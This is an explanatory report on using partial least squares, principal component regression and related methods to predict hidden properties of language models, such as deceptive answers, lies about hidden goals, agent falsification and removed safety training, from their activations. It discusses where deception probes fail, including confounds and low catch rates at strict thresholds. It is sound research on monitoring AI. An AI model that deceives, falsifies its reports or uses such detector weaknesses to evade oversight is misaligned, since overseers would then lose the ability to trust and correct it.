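# Predicting hidden properties of neural networks from their activations with latent-variable regression

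## What is measured, and what is inferred from it?

Latent-variable regression is a family of statistical methods for predicting one quantity from many correlated measurements. The methods are widely used in chemometrics, the statistical analysis of chemical data, where a standard task is to estimate a substance's concentration from a spectrum. Predicting hidden properties of a neural network from its activations is a similar problem. A language model computes thousands of correlated activations for every word it processes, and some of these may carry information that its output does not show, such as whether an answer is a lie.

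Wheat is a simple example of the chemist's problem. The price of a harvest depends partly on its protein content. In the usual laboratory test for protein, the Kjeldahl method, a technician digests ground grain in acid and titrates the nitrogen, which uses up the sample. A near-infrared spectrometer leaves the sample unchanged and measures how much light the sample reflects at each of several hundred wavelengths. Water, starch and fat absorb light in bands that overlap with those of protein, so no single wavelength is enough to determine the protein content, and the chemist needs a rule that combines many.

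In *Unveiling the potential*, Özdoğan and Gowen (2025) predicted the protein content of 38 Turkish wheat varieties from their spectra. They took four 10-gram batches of each variety, 152 in all, recorded each batch's spectrum at 950 wavelengths, and measured its protein by the Kjeldahl method. They fitted a partial least squares (PLS) regression to 114 of the batches. PLS compresses the wavelengths into a few weighted sums and predicts protein from those. They then used the regression to predict protein in the other 38 batches. For flour, the predictions accounted for 80 to 86% of the variance in measured protein, depending on how they preprocessed the spectra. The typical error was about 0.6 percentage points, and the wheat ranged from roughly 9 to 15.5% protein.

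Chemists call the fitting step calibration. The 114 batches are the calibration set, the Kjeldahl results are the reference values, and the 38 held-back batches are a validation set. Machine learning has different words for most of these, and *From Latent Variables to Large Language Models* (2026), a glossary in the trade magazine *Spectroscopy*, lists the equivalents. For example, calibration data is called "training data" in machine learning.

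*Near-Infrared Hyperspectral Imaging Applications in Food Analysis* (Engstrøm, 2025) arranges spectra in a matrix X, with one row per sample and one column per wavelength, and puts the reference values in a second matrix, or in a single column y when there is only one property to predict. The same layout works for a neural network. Each row of X holds the activations for one case, which are the numbers the network computed while processing it. Each entry of y holds the reference value for that case, such as 1 for a deceptive answer and 0 for an honest one, or a number on a scale.

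Ordinary least squares would look for the weights b that make Xb as close as possible to y, and the textbook solution is

$$b = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

The inverse in that formula does not exist when X has more columns than rows, or when some columns are exact combinations of others. Suppose two wavelengths gave identical readings in every calibration sample. Weights of 1 and 1 would then give the same predictions on those samples as weights of 100 and −98. On a new sample where the two readings differ by 0.01, their predictions would differ by about 1. Latent-variable methods avoid this problem by regressing on a few combined variables instead of the hundreds of original ones.

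### Where the numbers in a row come from

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

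Here, an activation is a copy of that vector at one layer for one token. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. A 200-token answer therefore yields about 26 million numbers, and the researcher has to choose which of them go into the row.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression fitted to a network's activations while the network itself stays unchanged. It is usually a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. A probe's accuracy depends on which layer's activations it uses. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025) fitted linear probes to models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones. Accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle ones and fell slightly towards the end.

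The choice of token also matters. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses the last token of the response, on the reasoning that by then the model has fully committed to an honest or a deceptive answer. The alternative is pooling, which averages the activations over several tokens. Pooling uses more of the response, but the average can largely reflect response length. In the experiments of *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a few components dominated the averaged activations, and the largest of them tracked response length. On such data, a latent-variable regression that keeps the directions of greatest variance would keep response length first.

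Labelled cases are usually scarcer than variables. A contrast set of 32 prompts is not unusual, and with 4,096 variables that makes 128 variables per case. The wheat study, with 950 wavelengths and 114 batches, had about eight. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a project of the safety organisation FAR.AI, is the main exception, with 163,016 labelled transcripts. But these fall into only 28 families, each sharing a construction or a topic, so they amount to far fewer than 163,016 independent cases.

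Nearly all the evidence on language models comes from linear probes or more elaborate classifiers, not PLS. The probe results are still relevant to PLS, because a fitted PLS regression also assigns one weight to each activation and differs only in how it chooses the weights. If no weighted sum of the activations separates lies from honest answers, PLS will fail too. Of these studies, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* comes closest to latent-variable regression. In a side experiment, it fits probes to the leading 1 to 50 principal components of the activations, which is the classification counterpart of principal component regression.

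### A property of one response, or of a whole model

To predict whether an answer is deceptive, a researcher can use each response as a row of X and collect thousands of rows from a single model. To predict whether somebody has removed a model's safety training, each row has to represent a whole model, so running ten thousand prompts through one model still gives one row.

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, worked on the second question. He ran 16 pairs of prompts through each model, one harmful and one harmless on a similar theme (how to build an explosive device, how to build a birdhouse), and took the activation at the last token. He then drew a line between the average harmful activation and the average harmless one, and measured how far apart the two groups lie along it:

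$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the group means along the line and σ is the spread within the groups. This reduces each model to a number comparable across models, though it is neither PLS nor a trained probe. Raw activations are not directly comparable because models differ in width, and the 17th activation in one model need not mean the same thing as the 17th in another.

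Most models with intact safety training scored above 4.5, and two base models without any scored below 1. To test the method, Messenger left out each of 14 models in turn, set the thresholds on the other 13, and classified the one left out. He got 10 right. With 14 models, each error changes the accuracy by seven percentage points, so 71% is a very rough figure. One of the misclassified models, which had been fine-tuned, scored 5.45, typical of intact safety training, but complied with 97% of the harmful requests in a behavioural test. Another was labelled as an ordinary instruction-tuned model but scored 1.39 and complied with 95%. Its low score was consistent with its behaviour, so the label was probably wrong.

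### Why look inside at all

A model works with thousands of numbers at each step but emits one token, so its text shows only a small part of what it computed. If it works out a true answer and then gives a false one, some trace of the true answer may well remain in the residual stream.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. Both deny having a particular hidden goal, but one is telling the truth and the other is lying. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure, so a monitor given only the text has no basis for telling them apart. A classifier using the activations distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a lie) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

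The classifier was a small transformer that takes in many layers and tokens at once, so the result does not show that a linear probe or a PLS regression would do as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues also note that an earlier group tested probes in this setting and found them ineffective. On this evidence, the activations contained the information, but extracting it took a larger dataset and a more flexible classifier.

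AUROC can also overstate how useful a detector is, because it averages over every threshold, while anyone acting on the alarms will use a strict one. They need to know how many positives the detector still catches when its false-positive rate, the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, is low. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a linear probe that looks for falsification by AI agents. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

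To see what such numbers mean in use, imagine 100,000 responses of which 100 are deceptive, and a detector that catches 57% of them at a false-positive rate of 2%. It would raise 57 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones. (The real case is messier, since *AgentDecept* counts false alarms per turn and catches per run.)

In the same experiment, the agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, a different model that processed the transcripts afterwards. Anything the probe detected must therefore have been in the text. Such a probe may be useful for auditing, but the result is not evidence that activations reveal information that is missing from the output.

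A probe can rank responses well and still give scores that are inaccurate as probabilities. If the probabilities are accurate, about ninety of every hundred responses scored at 0.9 should turn out to be deceptive. Machine learning usually calls this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies "calibration", but chemists use that word for fitting the regression, so this report calls it probability calibration. Halving every score a probe gives would leave its AUROC unchanged but ruin its probability calibration. Chemometrics has a related idea. *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (2025) adjusts the uncertainties attached to predictions, and one of its test cases is PLS on near-infrared spectra of corn.

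### Where the parallel with spectra is weak

The algebra carries over from chemistry to neural networks without much trouble. Two things that make chemists trust the result do not.

Wheat protein content has an agreed definition. The definition is partly a matter of convention, since the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) certifies protein on a fixed basis of 12% moisture, but two competent laboratories that follow it will get nearly the same number. No comparable laboratory test can show whether a model's answer is deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the label depends on what the model believes and wants, which may not have a determinate answer for current models. Hollinsworth and colleagues use a narrower definition, statements that the model believes to be false, but applying it still requires a test for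 belief.

The other is a physical law, the Beer-Lambert law, which *The Evolution of Chemometrics* (Wetzel, 2026) treats as the basis of spectroscopic calibration. Under this law, absorbance rises in proportion to concentration. If several substances are present, their contributions add up, so a weighted sum of absorbances at different wavelengths is the right kind of rule to look for. Chemists can also use the law to check a calibration. The bonds in protein absorb at known wavelengths (around 2,055 and 2,175 nanometres, among others), so a sensible calibration for protein should put weight there.

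Even in chemistry, particle size, temperature and solvent all disturb the proportionality, according to Spectroscopy's *Artificial Intelligence as the Next Layer of Chemometrics* (2026). For its official wheat measurements, USDA uses a neural network calibrated on over 30,000 samples. These include grain that technicians had chilled to 0 °C or warmed to 40 °C, so that the effects of temperature would not be mistaken for differences in protein. The analysts could do this because they knew that temperature matters, but there is no comparable list of what disturbs a deception probe.

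Chemists can also end up relying on a correlate. Özdoğan and Gowen got their best PLS results for protein with a camera that covers visible light and only the short end of the near-infrared, and they link the useful visible wavelengths to pigments that may correlate with protein content. When they held out nine whole varieties instead of random batches, the variance PLS explained fell from 87% to 65% with preprocessed spectra and from 74% to 12% with raw spectra. A plausible explanation is that colour relates to protein differently across varieties, though the study does not test this.

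It is not clear that a model's activations contain anything more than correlates of deception. Smith and colleagues argue that for a detector to generalise, the model would need some consistent mechanism that is active whenever it deceives. Such a mechanism might exist. But they also describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, a pattern an opponent could learn to exploit, even though nothing inside the program represents "discovered attack" and it finds every such move through a fresh search. They do not think language models work in quite this way, but if deception were like this, a regression could still fit the calibration set well by using whatever those cases had in common, and it would have no basis for predicting deception in a new case.

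## How do principal component regression and partial least squares work?

A regression can fit its calibration set by using the wrong feature. Suppose a network's activations have two coordinates, topic and deception. The topic coordinate is 4 when a question is about medicine and −4 when it is about law. The deception coordinate is 1 when the answer is deceptive and −1 when it is honest. The calibration set contains a deceptive answer about medicine, with activation (4, 1) and reference value 1, and an honest answer about law, with activation (−4, −1) and reference value −1.

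The weights (0, 1), which use only the deception coordinate, and (0.25, 0), which use only the topic coordinate, reproduce both reference values equally well, so there is no basis in the calibration set for choosing between them. But for an honest answer about medicine, (4, −1), the weights (0, 1) give −1 and the weights (0.25, 0) give 1.

Ordinary least squares always has this problem when variables outnumber cases. Some nonzero vector v then satisfies Xv = 0, so adding any multiple of v to the weights leaves every fitted value unchanged. In the example, v is (1, −4), and the two solutions differ by a quarter of v. With 32 cases and 4,096 coordinates, the weights can move in at least 4,065 independent directions without affecting the fit. Least squares can usually also fit any labels perfectly, including labels assigned by tossing a coin, so a perfect fit to the calibration set is not evidence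 that the activations predict the property.

Many programs choose the shortest weight vector that fits, which here is (0.235, 0.059). These weights give the honest medical answer a score of 0.88, close to the value for deception. The topic gets four times the weight only because its numbers are four times as large. Principal component regression (PCR) and PLS return the same weights on these two cases. Both methods make the answer unique, but neither can separate topic from deception without additional cases in which the two don't occur together.

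Extra cases do not help much if the variables are nearly copies of each other. University College Dublin's *PLS TUTORIAL* (2013) has an example with six cases and two variables that never differ by as much as 0.1. Changing a single reading from 0.21 to 0.23 moves the least-squares weights from 10.3 and −6.92 to 2.96 and 0.28. PCR and PLS give 1.60 and 1.62 both times. (The example must use one component, because with two variables a second component would bring back the least-squares answer.)

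An analyst could instead discard most of the variables. Many commercial instruments did this in the 1980s, according to Helland (1988) in *On the structure of partial least squares regression*. He thought this probably wasted information, and he pointed out that a regression's accuracy is hard to judge when the analyst chose its variables using the same data.

### Principal component regression

PCR first summarises the activations without looking at the reference values, and then runs an ordinary regression on the summary. It has five steps.

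1. Centre the data. Subtract from each column of X its average over the calibration set, and do the same for y.
2. Scale the data, if desired, by dividing each column by its standard deviation.
3. Decompose X into principal components. The first is the direction in which the cases vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction is a list of weights, called loadings, and the loadings form the columns of a matrix V.
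4. Keep the first k columns, V_k, and compute each case's scores on them, T = XV_k. A case now has k numbers instead of thousands.
5. Regress y on the scores by ordinary least squares.

The last step works because the scores on different components are uncorrelated. The matrix to invert is therefore diagonal, and the coefficient of each component can be computed separately:

$$q_j = \frac{t_j^\top y}{d_j^2}, \qquad d_j^2 = t_j^\top t_j.$$

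Here t_j is the column of scores on component j, and d_j² measures how much the calibration cases vary along it. Multiplying the coefficients by the loadings gives one weight per original coordinate,

$$b_{\text{PCR}} = V_k\,q,$$

and the prediction for a new case x is

$$\hat{y} = \bar{y} + (x - \bar{x})^\top b_{\text{PCR}}.$$

If step 2 scaled the data, the new case needs the same scaling. The averages, scales and loadings all come from the calibration set, because recomputing them on the new cases would change the meaning of the scores. *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* likewise projects held-back cases onto the training loadings.

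Adding an honest answer about medicine and a deceptive one about law gives the toy calibration set all four combinations of topic and honesty. The activations are now (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1), and the reference values are 1, −1, 1 and −1. All the averages are zero, so the data need no centring. The topic accounts for 94% of the variance in the activations, and the first principal component is the topic coordinate. Its scores are 4, 4, −4 and −4. Their products with the reference values sum to 4 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 0, so the regression coefficient is zero and one-component PCR predicts 0 for every case.

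The second component contained the information about deception. PCR left it out because topic affected the activations more than deception did. Topic is a nuisance property here, meaning a feature that affects the activations but is not the one sought. With k = 2, PCR would recover the correct weights, (0, 1). In a real activation, though, a property that causes little variance might appear in the 200th component, and an analyst with 100 cases could not keep that many components.

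### Partial least squares

PLS uses the reference values when it chooses the components. *University of Girona's *Regression analysis with many variables** gives the criterion: find the weighted sum of the variables that maximises

$$\text{Corr}^2(y, \text{score}) \times \text{Var}(\text{score}).$$

PLS chooses the weights that maximise the covariance between the score and the reference value. The weights must have a fixed length, since otherwise scaling them up would always increase the covariance. The covariance increases with both the score's variance and its correlation with the reference value. Maximising the variance alone would give the first principal component, and maximising the correlation alone would give least squares.

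The usual way to compute it is an algorithm called NIPALS, short for non-linear iterative partial least squares. The name also covers a way of computing ordinary principal components. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, in IUPAC's *non-linear iterative partial least squares*, describes that version as extracting one component, subtracting what it explains from the data, and repeating. PLS has the same loop with y added. Helland sets it out for a single reference value as follows, starting from E₀ = X and f₀ = y, both centred. For each component a = 1, 2, …, k, compute

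$$w_a = E_{a-1}^\top f_{a-1}, \qquad t_a = E_{a-1} w_a,$$

$$p_a = \frac{E_{a-1}^\top t_a}{t_a^\top t_a}, \qquad q_a = \frac{f_{a-1}^\top t_a}{t_a^\top t_a},$$

$$E_a = E_{a-1} - t_a p_a^\top, \qquad f_a = f_{a-1} - q_a t_a.$$

The weight vector w gives each coordinate a weight proportional to its covariance with the reference value. The score t is each case's weighted sum of coordinates. The loadings p come from regressing each coordinate on the score, and q comes from regressing the reference value on the score. These one-variable regressions give partial least squares its name. The last line, called deflation, removes what the score explains from the activations and the reference values, so each new component's scores are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

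On the four cases, the first step gives

$$w_1 = X^\top y = (0,\ 4).$$

The topic coordinate gets no weight, because medical and legal questions have equal numbers of deceptive answers and their contributions cancel. The scores are 4, −4, 4 and −4, and q₁ is 0.25, so the predictions are 1, −1, 1 and −1, which match y exactly. Nothing remains of y after deflation, so the algorithm stops.

With several components, the weights w₂, w₃ and so on apply to deflated activations, not to the originals. To get one weight per original coordinate, collect the w's as columns of W, the p's as columns of P and the q's in a vector q. Then

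$$b_{\text{PLS}} = W(P^\top W)^{-1} q.$$

For the four cases this gives (0, 1).

de Jong (1993), in *SIMPLS*, proposed an algorithm that avoids this conversion by computing every component directly from the original variables. With one reference value the scores are identical to those of NIPALS, according to the documentation of the statistics package SAS; with several reference values they differ slightly.

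Helland also explains that only principal components have both uncorrelated scores and loadings at right angles to each other. Principal components depend on X alone, so a PLS algorithm must give up one of these conditions to let y influence the components. NIPALS keeps the scores uncorrelated, while an alternative by the chemometrician Harald Martens keeps the loadings at right angles. Helland proves that both give the same predictions.

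PLS began outside chemistry, in the statistician Herman Wold's models of whole systems. His son Svante Wold and Martens did most of the work of turning it into a calibration method, and it spread among chemists before statisticians had studied it much. Helland wrote that the choice of weights was probably its most poorly motivated step. He also reported an older complaint that this kind of calibration confuses cause and effect, because concentration determines the spectrum but the regression predicts concentration from the spectrum. In simulations from 1967, the statistician Krutchkoff found that regressing the quantity to be predicted on the measurement could greatly reduce the error. Many later writers agreed, but only for predictions over a limited range. The regression's success is therefore little evidence of how well it will predict values far from those in the calibration set.

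Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, compared the two methods on actual activations. They asked Llama-2-13B for facts such as people's birth years and predicted its numerical answers from its 5,120-coordinate activations. They chose PLS because principal component analysis gives no way to direct the search towards the answers. Seven PLS components accounted for 91% of the variance in the birth years the model gave, while PCR yielded no comparably small set of predictive components. The study does not establish what the leading principal components captured, so the resemblance to the four-case example may be superficial.

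### Scaling, and a less convenient example

The four cases flatter PLS, because topic and deception are perfectly balanced. Suppose instead that human raters supply the reference values on a continuous scale, and that they rate medical answers 0.2 too high and legal answers 0.2 too low. The reference values become 1.2, −0.8, 0.8 and −1.2. Now

$$X^\top y = (3.2,\ 4),$$

so the first PLS component gives the topic nearly as much weight as deception. The topic explains only 4% of the variance in the ratings, but its own variance is 16 times that of the deception coordinate, and the PLS criterion multiplies the two. One-component PLS predicts 0.32 for the honest medical answer, whose rating was −0.8. It gets the sign wrong for the deceptive legal answer as well, and overall it explains 23% of the variance in the ratings.

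A second component repairs this. After deflation, what remains of the four activations lies on the line through (−1, 0.8), and the scores along that line account for everything still unexplained. The two components together give weights of (0.05, 1), the same as least squares. (Those weights reproduce the raters' bias too, since no regression can know that the reference values are wrong.)

Scaling also fixes this problem. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns both into columns of 1 and −1. Their covariances with the ratings become 0.2 for topic and 1 for deception, so one PLS component fits the ratings exactly. Scaling helps PCR less, because both coordinates now have equal variance and the first principal component could point in any direction.

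If an analyst multiplies a coordinate by ten, least squares divides its weight by ten and makes the same predictions. Helland notes that PCR and PLS lack this property, so their results depend on the units of measurement. Scaling the coordinates to equal variance prevents a few with large values from dominating, but it also gives a coordinate that varies by 0.01, perhaps from noise alone, as much influence as one that varies by 10. *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* treats scaling as optional because the raw sizes of some spectral measurements have physical meaning. No similar argument settles the choice for activations, so it is sensible to try both scaled and unscaled activations on a validation set.

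### What each method does to the least-squares weights

Ridge regression is the other common remedy for correlated variables. It keeps every variable but adds a penalty on large weights:

$$b_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

With the added term, the inverse exists for any λ above zero. Logistic-regression probes often use the same kind of penalty, so ridge is the standard probing method most similar to PCR and PLS.

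Rosipal and Trejo describe PCR, PLS and ridge as shrinkage estimators, which pull the weights towards zero to make them more stable. Druilhet and Mom (2006) note that the weight vector as a whole is shorter than the least-squares one, but that this does not determine how it changes in any particular direction. They cite a 1993 comparison by Frank and Friedman, who examined the three methods one principal component at a time.

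In those terms the differences are easy to derive. Each method multiplies the least-squares weight along component j by some factor. For PCR the factor is 1 if the component is among the k retained and 0 otherwise. For ridge it is

$$\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2 + \lambda},$$

which is always below 1 and is smallest for the components with the least variance. For PLS with one component it is

$$\frac{d_j^2}{D},$$

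where D is an average of the d_j², weighted by each component's squared covariance with y. Any direction whose variance is above that average gets a factor greater than 1. PLS can therefore enlarge a weight even while it shortens the vector.

In the example with biased raters, d² is 64 for topic and 4 for deception, and D is 27.4. PLS multiplies the topic weight by 2.3 and the deception weight by 0.15.

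| Method | Weight on topic | Weight on deception | Variance in ratings explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.050 | 1.000 | 100% |
| PCR, one component | 0.050 | 0 | 4% |
| PLS, one component | 0.117 | 0.146 | 23% |
| Ridge, λ = 4 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 76% |

The table doesn't show that ridge or least squares is better in general. These ratings contain no random noise, so shrinkage can only hurt, and the ridge result depends on λ. At λ = 64, the ridge weights would be 0.025 and 0.059, and ridge would also get the sign wrong for the honest medical answer. All three shrinkage methods in effect assume that high-variance directions are more likely to matter. That is often reasonable for spectra, where a chemist can choose the samples and reduce the instrument noise. In activations, the directions with the most variance may instead reflect topic or response length.

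### How many components to keep

A regression with too few components misses part of the property, as one-component PCR did, and statisticians call this error bias. Adding too many components makes the regression start to fit chance patterns in the calibration set, so its weights would vary considerably from one calibration set to another, which is called variance.

For PCR the trade-off has a simple form. Assume that the reference values equal a weighted sum of the activations plus random noise with variance s², and let β_j be the true weight along component j. For n cases with the same activations as the calibration set, the part of the average squared error that depends on k is

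$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(k s^2 + \sum_{j>k} d_j^2 \beta_j^2\Big).$$

Each retained component adds s²/n to the expected squared error, and each omitted one adds d_j²β_j²/n. A component is therefore worth keeping if d_j²β_j² exceeds s². A component with little variance is worth keeping only if its true weight is large.

The estimated weight along component j has variance s²/d_j², so the weights along low-variance components are the least certain. This does little harm if new cases vary as little along those components as the calibration cases did. But if the target cases, on which the prediction will be used, have ten times the spread along one of them, that component contributes a hundred times as much to the squared error.

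No formula this simple exists for PLS, because noise in the reference values affects the components themselves. For example, if 32 cases have 4,096 coordinates of independent random noise with variance 1, and coin tosses assign their labels of 1 and −1, a single PLS component explains about 99% of the variance in the labels, while one principal component would explain about 3%. The PLS weight vector X'y adds up the activations of all the cases, each multiplied by its label. When PLS computes a case's score, the case's own activation contributes about 4,096 times its label, and the other 31 cases together contribute random noise of about 360. The score is therefore nearly proportional to the label. Actual activations are strongly correlated, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

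A PLS model with three components is therefore not necessarily simpler than a PCR model with ten. Helland cites simulations in which PLS reached its lowest prediction error with fewer components than PCR, but the two methods had similar accuracy.

A useful safeguard is to shuffle the reference values and refit the regression. Heinzerling and Inui did this, and also tried random vectors in place of the activations. Neither control produced predictive components, so PLS's flexibility alone does not explain their results.

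Analysts usually choose k by cross-validation. They divide the labelled cases into several parts, fit the regression on all but one part, predict the part left out, and repeat this for every part. They then choose the k with the lowest average error. Centring, scaling and the search for components have to be redone in each round without the left-out cases, since otherwise those cases influence the fit. If cases share a scenario or a prompt template, each group needs to stay together, or near-duplicates of a left-out case will remain in the calibration set. This procedure finds a k that suits cases like the labelled ones, but a different set of components may transfer better to other cases.

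Ridge needs the same procedure to choose λ. Helland argued that PLS has an advantage over PCR because it offers a single natural order for adding components, whereas PCR users disagreed about which ones to delete. He also argued that PLS needs less computation, which mattered more in 1988 than it does now.

### Yes/no properties and curved relations

Much of what researchers want to predict about language models has only two values, such as deceptive or honest. PLS handles this by coding the reference values as 1 and 0 and running the same algorithm. After centring, the first weight vector is

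$$X^\top y = \frac{n_1 n_0}{n}\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative cases and μ₁ and μ₀ are their average activations. The first PLS component is thus the line from one class average to the other. Messenger used the same construction when he measured the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, so his measure corresponds to the first step of a PLS regression on unscaled activations.

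Later components adjust this line for variation within each class. If there are more cases than variables and PLS keeps every component, the result is the least-squares solution. With two classes, that solution points in the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant, which gives less weight to directions in which members of the same class differ widely. The number of components, k, therefore determines where a PLS classifier falls between the one-component line and Fisher's discriminant.

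The predictions are not probabilities, since they can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Squared error also penalises a deceptive case (labelled 1) predicted at 1.8 as heavily as one predicted at 0.2, although 1.8 is on the correct side of the threshold. Logistic regression does not have this flaw. A threshold of 0.5 is also not always sensible for PLS. If only one case in ten is positive, the predictions average 0.1, and many true positives may stay below 0.5. It is better to choose the threshold on a validation set so that the false-positive rate is one the user can tolerate. A logistic regression on the PLS scores can turn them into probabilities, but their calibration needs to be checked separately.

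A linear rule can fail completely when the meaning of one coordinate depends on another. In the example with four activations, if a positive second coordinate indicates deception in medical answers but honesty in legal ones, the reference values become 1, −1, −1 and 1. X'y is then (0, 0), so PLS stops without finding any components.

Kernel PLS, which Rosipal and Trejo introduced, can handle such relations. The first PLS score is XX'y, where each entry of XX' is the dot product of two cases and measures their similarity. Kernel PLS replaces the dot product with another similarity measure and leaves the rest of the algorithm mostly unchanged. If that measure is (1 + dot product)², the calculation implicitly includes products of coordinates, and one component predicts all four reference values exactly.

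This flexibility makes it easier to fit noise. It also leaves the analyst without a single vector of weights to inspect, because each prediction depends on the new case's similarity to the calibration cases. Some popular similarity measures fall to nearly zero with distance, so a model that uses one gives almost the same prediction for every case far from the whole calibration set, regardless of its activation.

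## What have these regressions recovered from language models when test cases resemble the calibration set?

The clearest results for PLS on a language model's activations concern simple facts about people and places. Heinzerling and Inui ran six regressions, including the one on birth year. For each numeric property, they drew 1,000 well-known entities from Wikidata, asked Llama-2-13B a short question about each one, and took the activation at the last token of the entity's name, about 30% of the way through the layers. R² in the table is the share of the variance in the model's answers that the regression accounts for.

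| Property | Best R² | Components at the best R² | Components for 95% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 4 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 12 | 4 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 | 5 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 6 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 4 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 2 |

Heinzerling and Inui's component counts imply that they computed R² on entities held out of the fit, though they do not say so outright. Their best R² for elevation came with three components, which could not have happened on the calibration set, where adding a component never worsens a PLS regression's fit. The held-out entities still closely resembled those used in the fit, because all were famous and the questions about a property shared the same English wording.

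The reference values were the model's own answers, whether right or wrong. The regression therefore predicted something that would appear in the output a moment later, which is easier than recovering something the output does not show.

In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to comparisons. They asked Llama-3-8B questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi, and predicted each person's birth year from the activation at the end of the name. Five PLS components gave an R² above 0.8 for birth year, death year and latitude. Results for birth year were similar in two other models. The researchers had first removed entities whose values the model got wrong, so these were favourable cases.

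PCR sometimes needs as few components as PLS. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave models lists of the form "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and asked what Box Z contained. They predicted the box's place in the list from the activation for its name in the question. The first principal component and the first PLS component each did this almost perfectly, probably because the prompts all followed one template, so a box's place in the list was one of the few things that varied. PCR did much worse at predicting the birth years of famous people, who differ in many other ways.

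Boxes later in the list also come later in the text. To separate list order from text position, Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of different lengths before the list. The component still followed the order of the boxes, and its correlation with filler length was almost zero.

More recent studies have mostly used PLS for other purposes. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) predicts people's brain responses from the hidden states of a GPT model. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) predicts reasoning accuracy at successive training checkpoints, but it uses singular vectors extracted from the network's modules instead of activations. *Can Large Language Models Imitate Human Speech for Clinical Assessment?* (2026) predicts the cognitive scores of 30 patients from sentence embeddings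 of their transcribed speech. In its preliminary comparison, PLS consistently did better than ridge regression on principal components. This supports using PLS when cases are very scarce, although the scores measured a property of the speakers, not the network.

### Does compression help when labels are few or wrong?

A regression on ten components has far fewer weights to estimate than one on thousands of activations, so compression should help most when labelled cases are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical, and fitted probes to Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each prompt.

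Kantamneni and colleagues were mainly interested in sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, in the hope that each number will stand for one recognisable concept. For each task, they kept the 16 or 128 numbers whose averages differed most between positive and negative cases and fitted a logistic regression to them. The first PLS component uses the same differences between class averages, but it weights every coordinate by its difference instead of discarding those with small differences.

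They compared these probes with five baselines. One was the classification counterpart of PCR, with 1 to 100 principal components and no penalty on the weights. Another was logistic regression on all the activations, with a penalty on large weights. The other three were nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 labelled cases, the penalised logistic regression had the highest AUROC on more tasks than any other baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by cutting the labelled cases to as few as two, varying the share of positive cases from 5% to 95%, or flipping up to half of the labels. The sparse-autoencoder probes did not improve average performance under any of these conditions.

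The experiments with scarce and unbalanced labels don't show whether PCR beats penalised logistic regression, because PCR was only one of several candidates from which Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best method for each task, using validation results. They then compared the outcome with and without sparse-autoencoder probes among the candidates. For flipped labels, they compared the sparse-autoencoder probe only with logistic regression. The study with 30 patients doesn't answer the question for PLS either, because it compared PLS with another compressed regression and not with a penalised regression on all the coordinates. For now, penalised logistic regression is the method that PLS or PCR would have to beat.

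One of the 113 tasks does suggest that compression can help when some labels are wrong. In a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the sentences where they disagreed, a probe using a single number from a sparse autoencoder matched the vote more often than a probe using 128 such numbers, which in turn matched it more often than logistic regression on the activations. Classifiers with fewer weights may have been less able to fit the wrong labels. But over all the sentences the three classifiers had about the same accuracy, and the majority vote is only an approximate guide to which labels are correct.

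### What does a good fit prove?

Another of these tasks was to distinguish text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. A single number from a sparse autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In this dataset, the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. Held-out cases from the same dataset have the same difference in punctuation, so validating on them would not reveal that a classifier relies on it.

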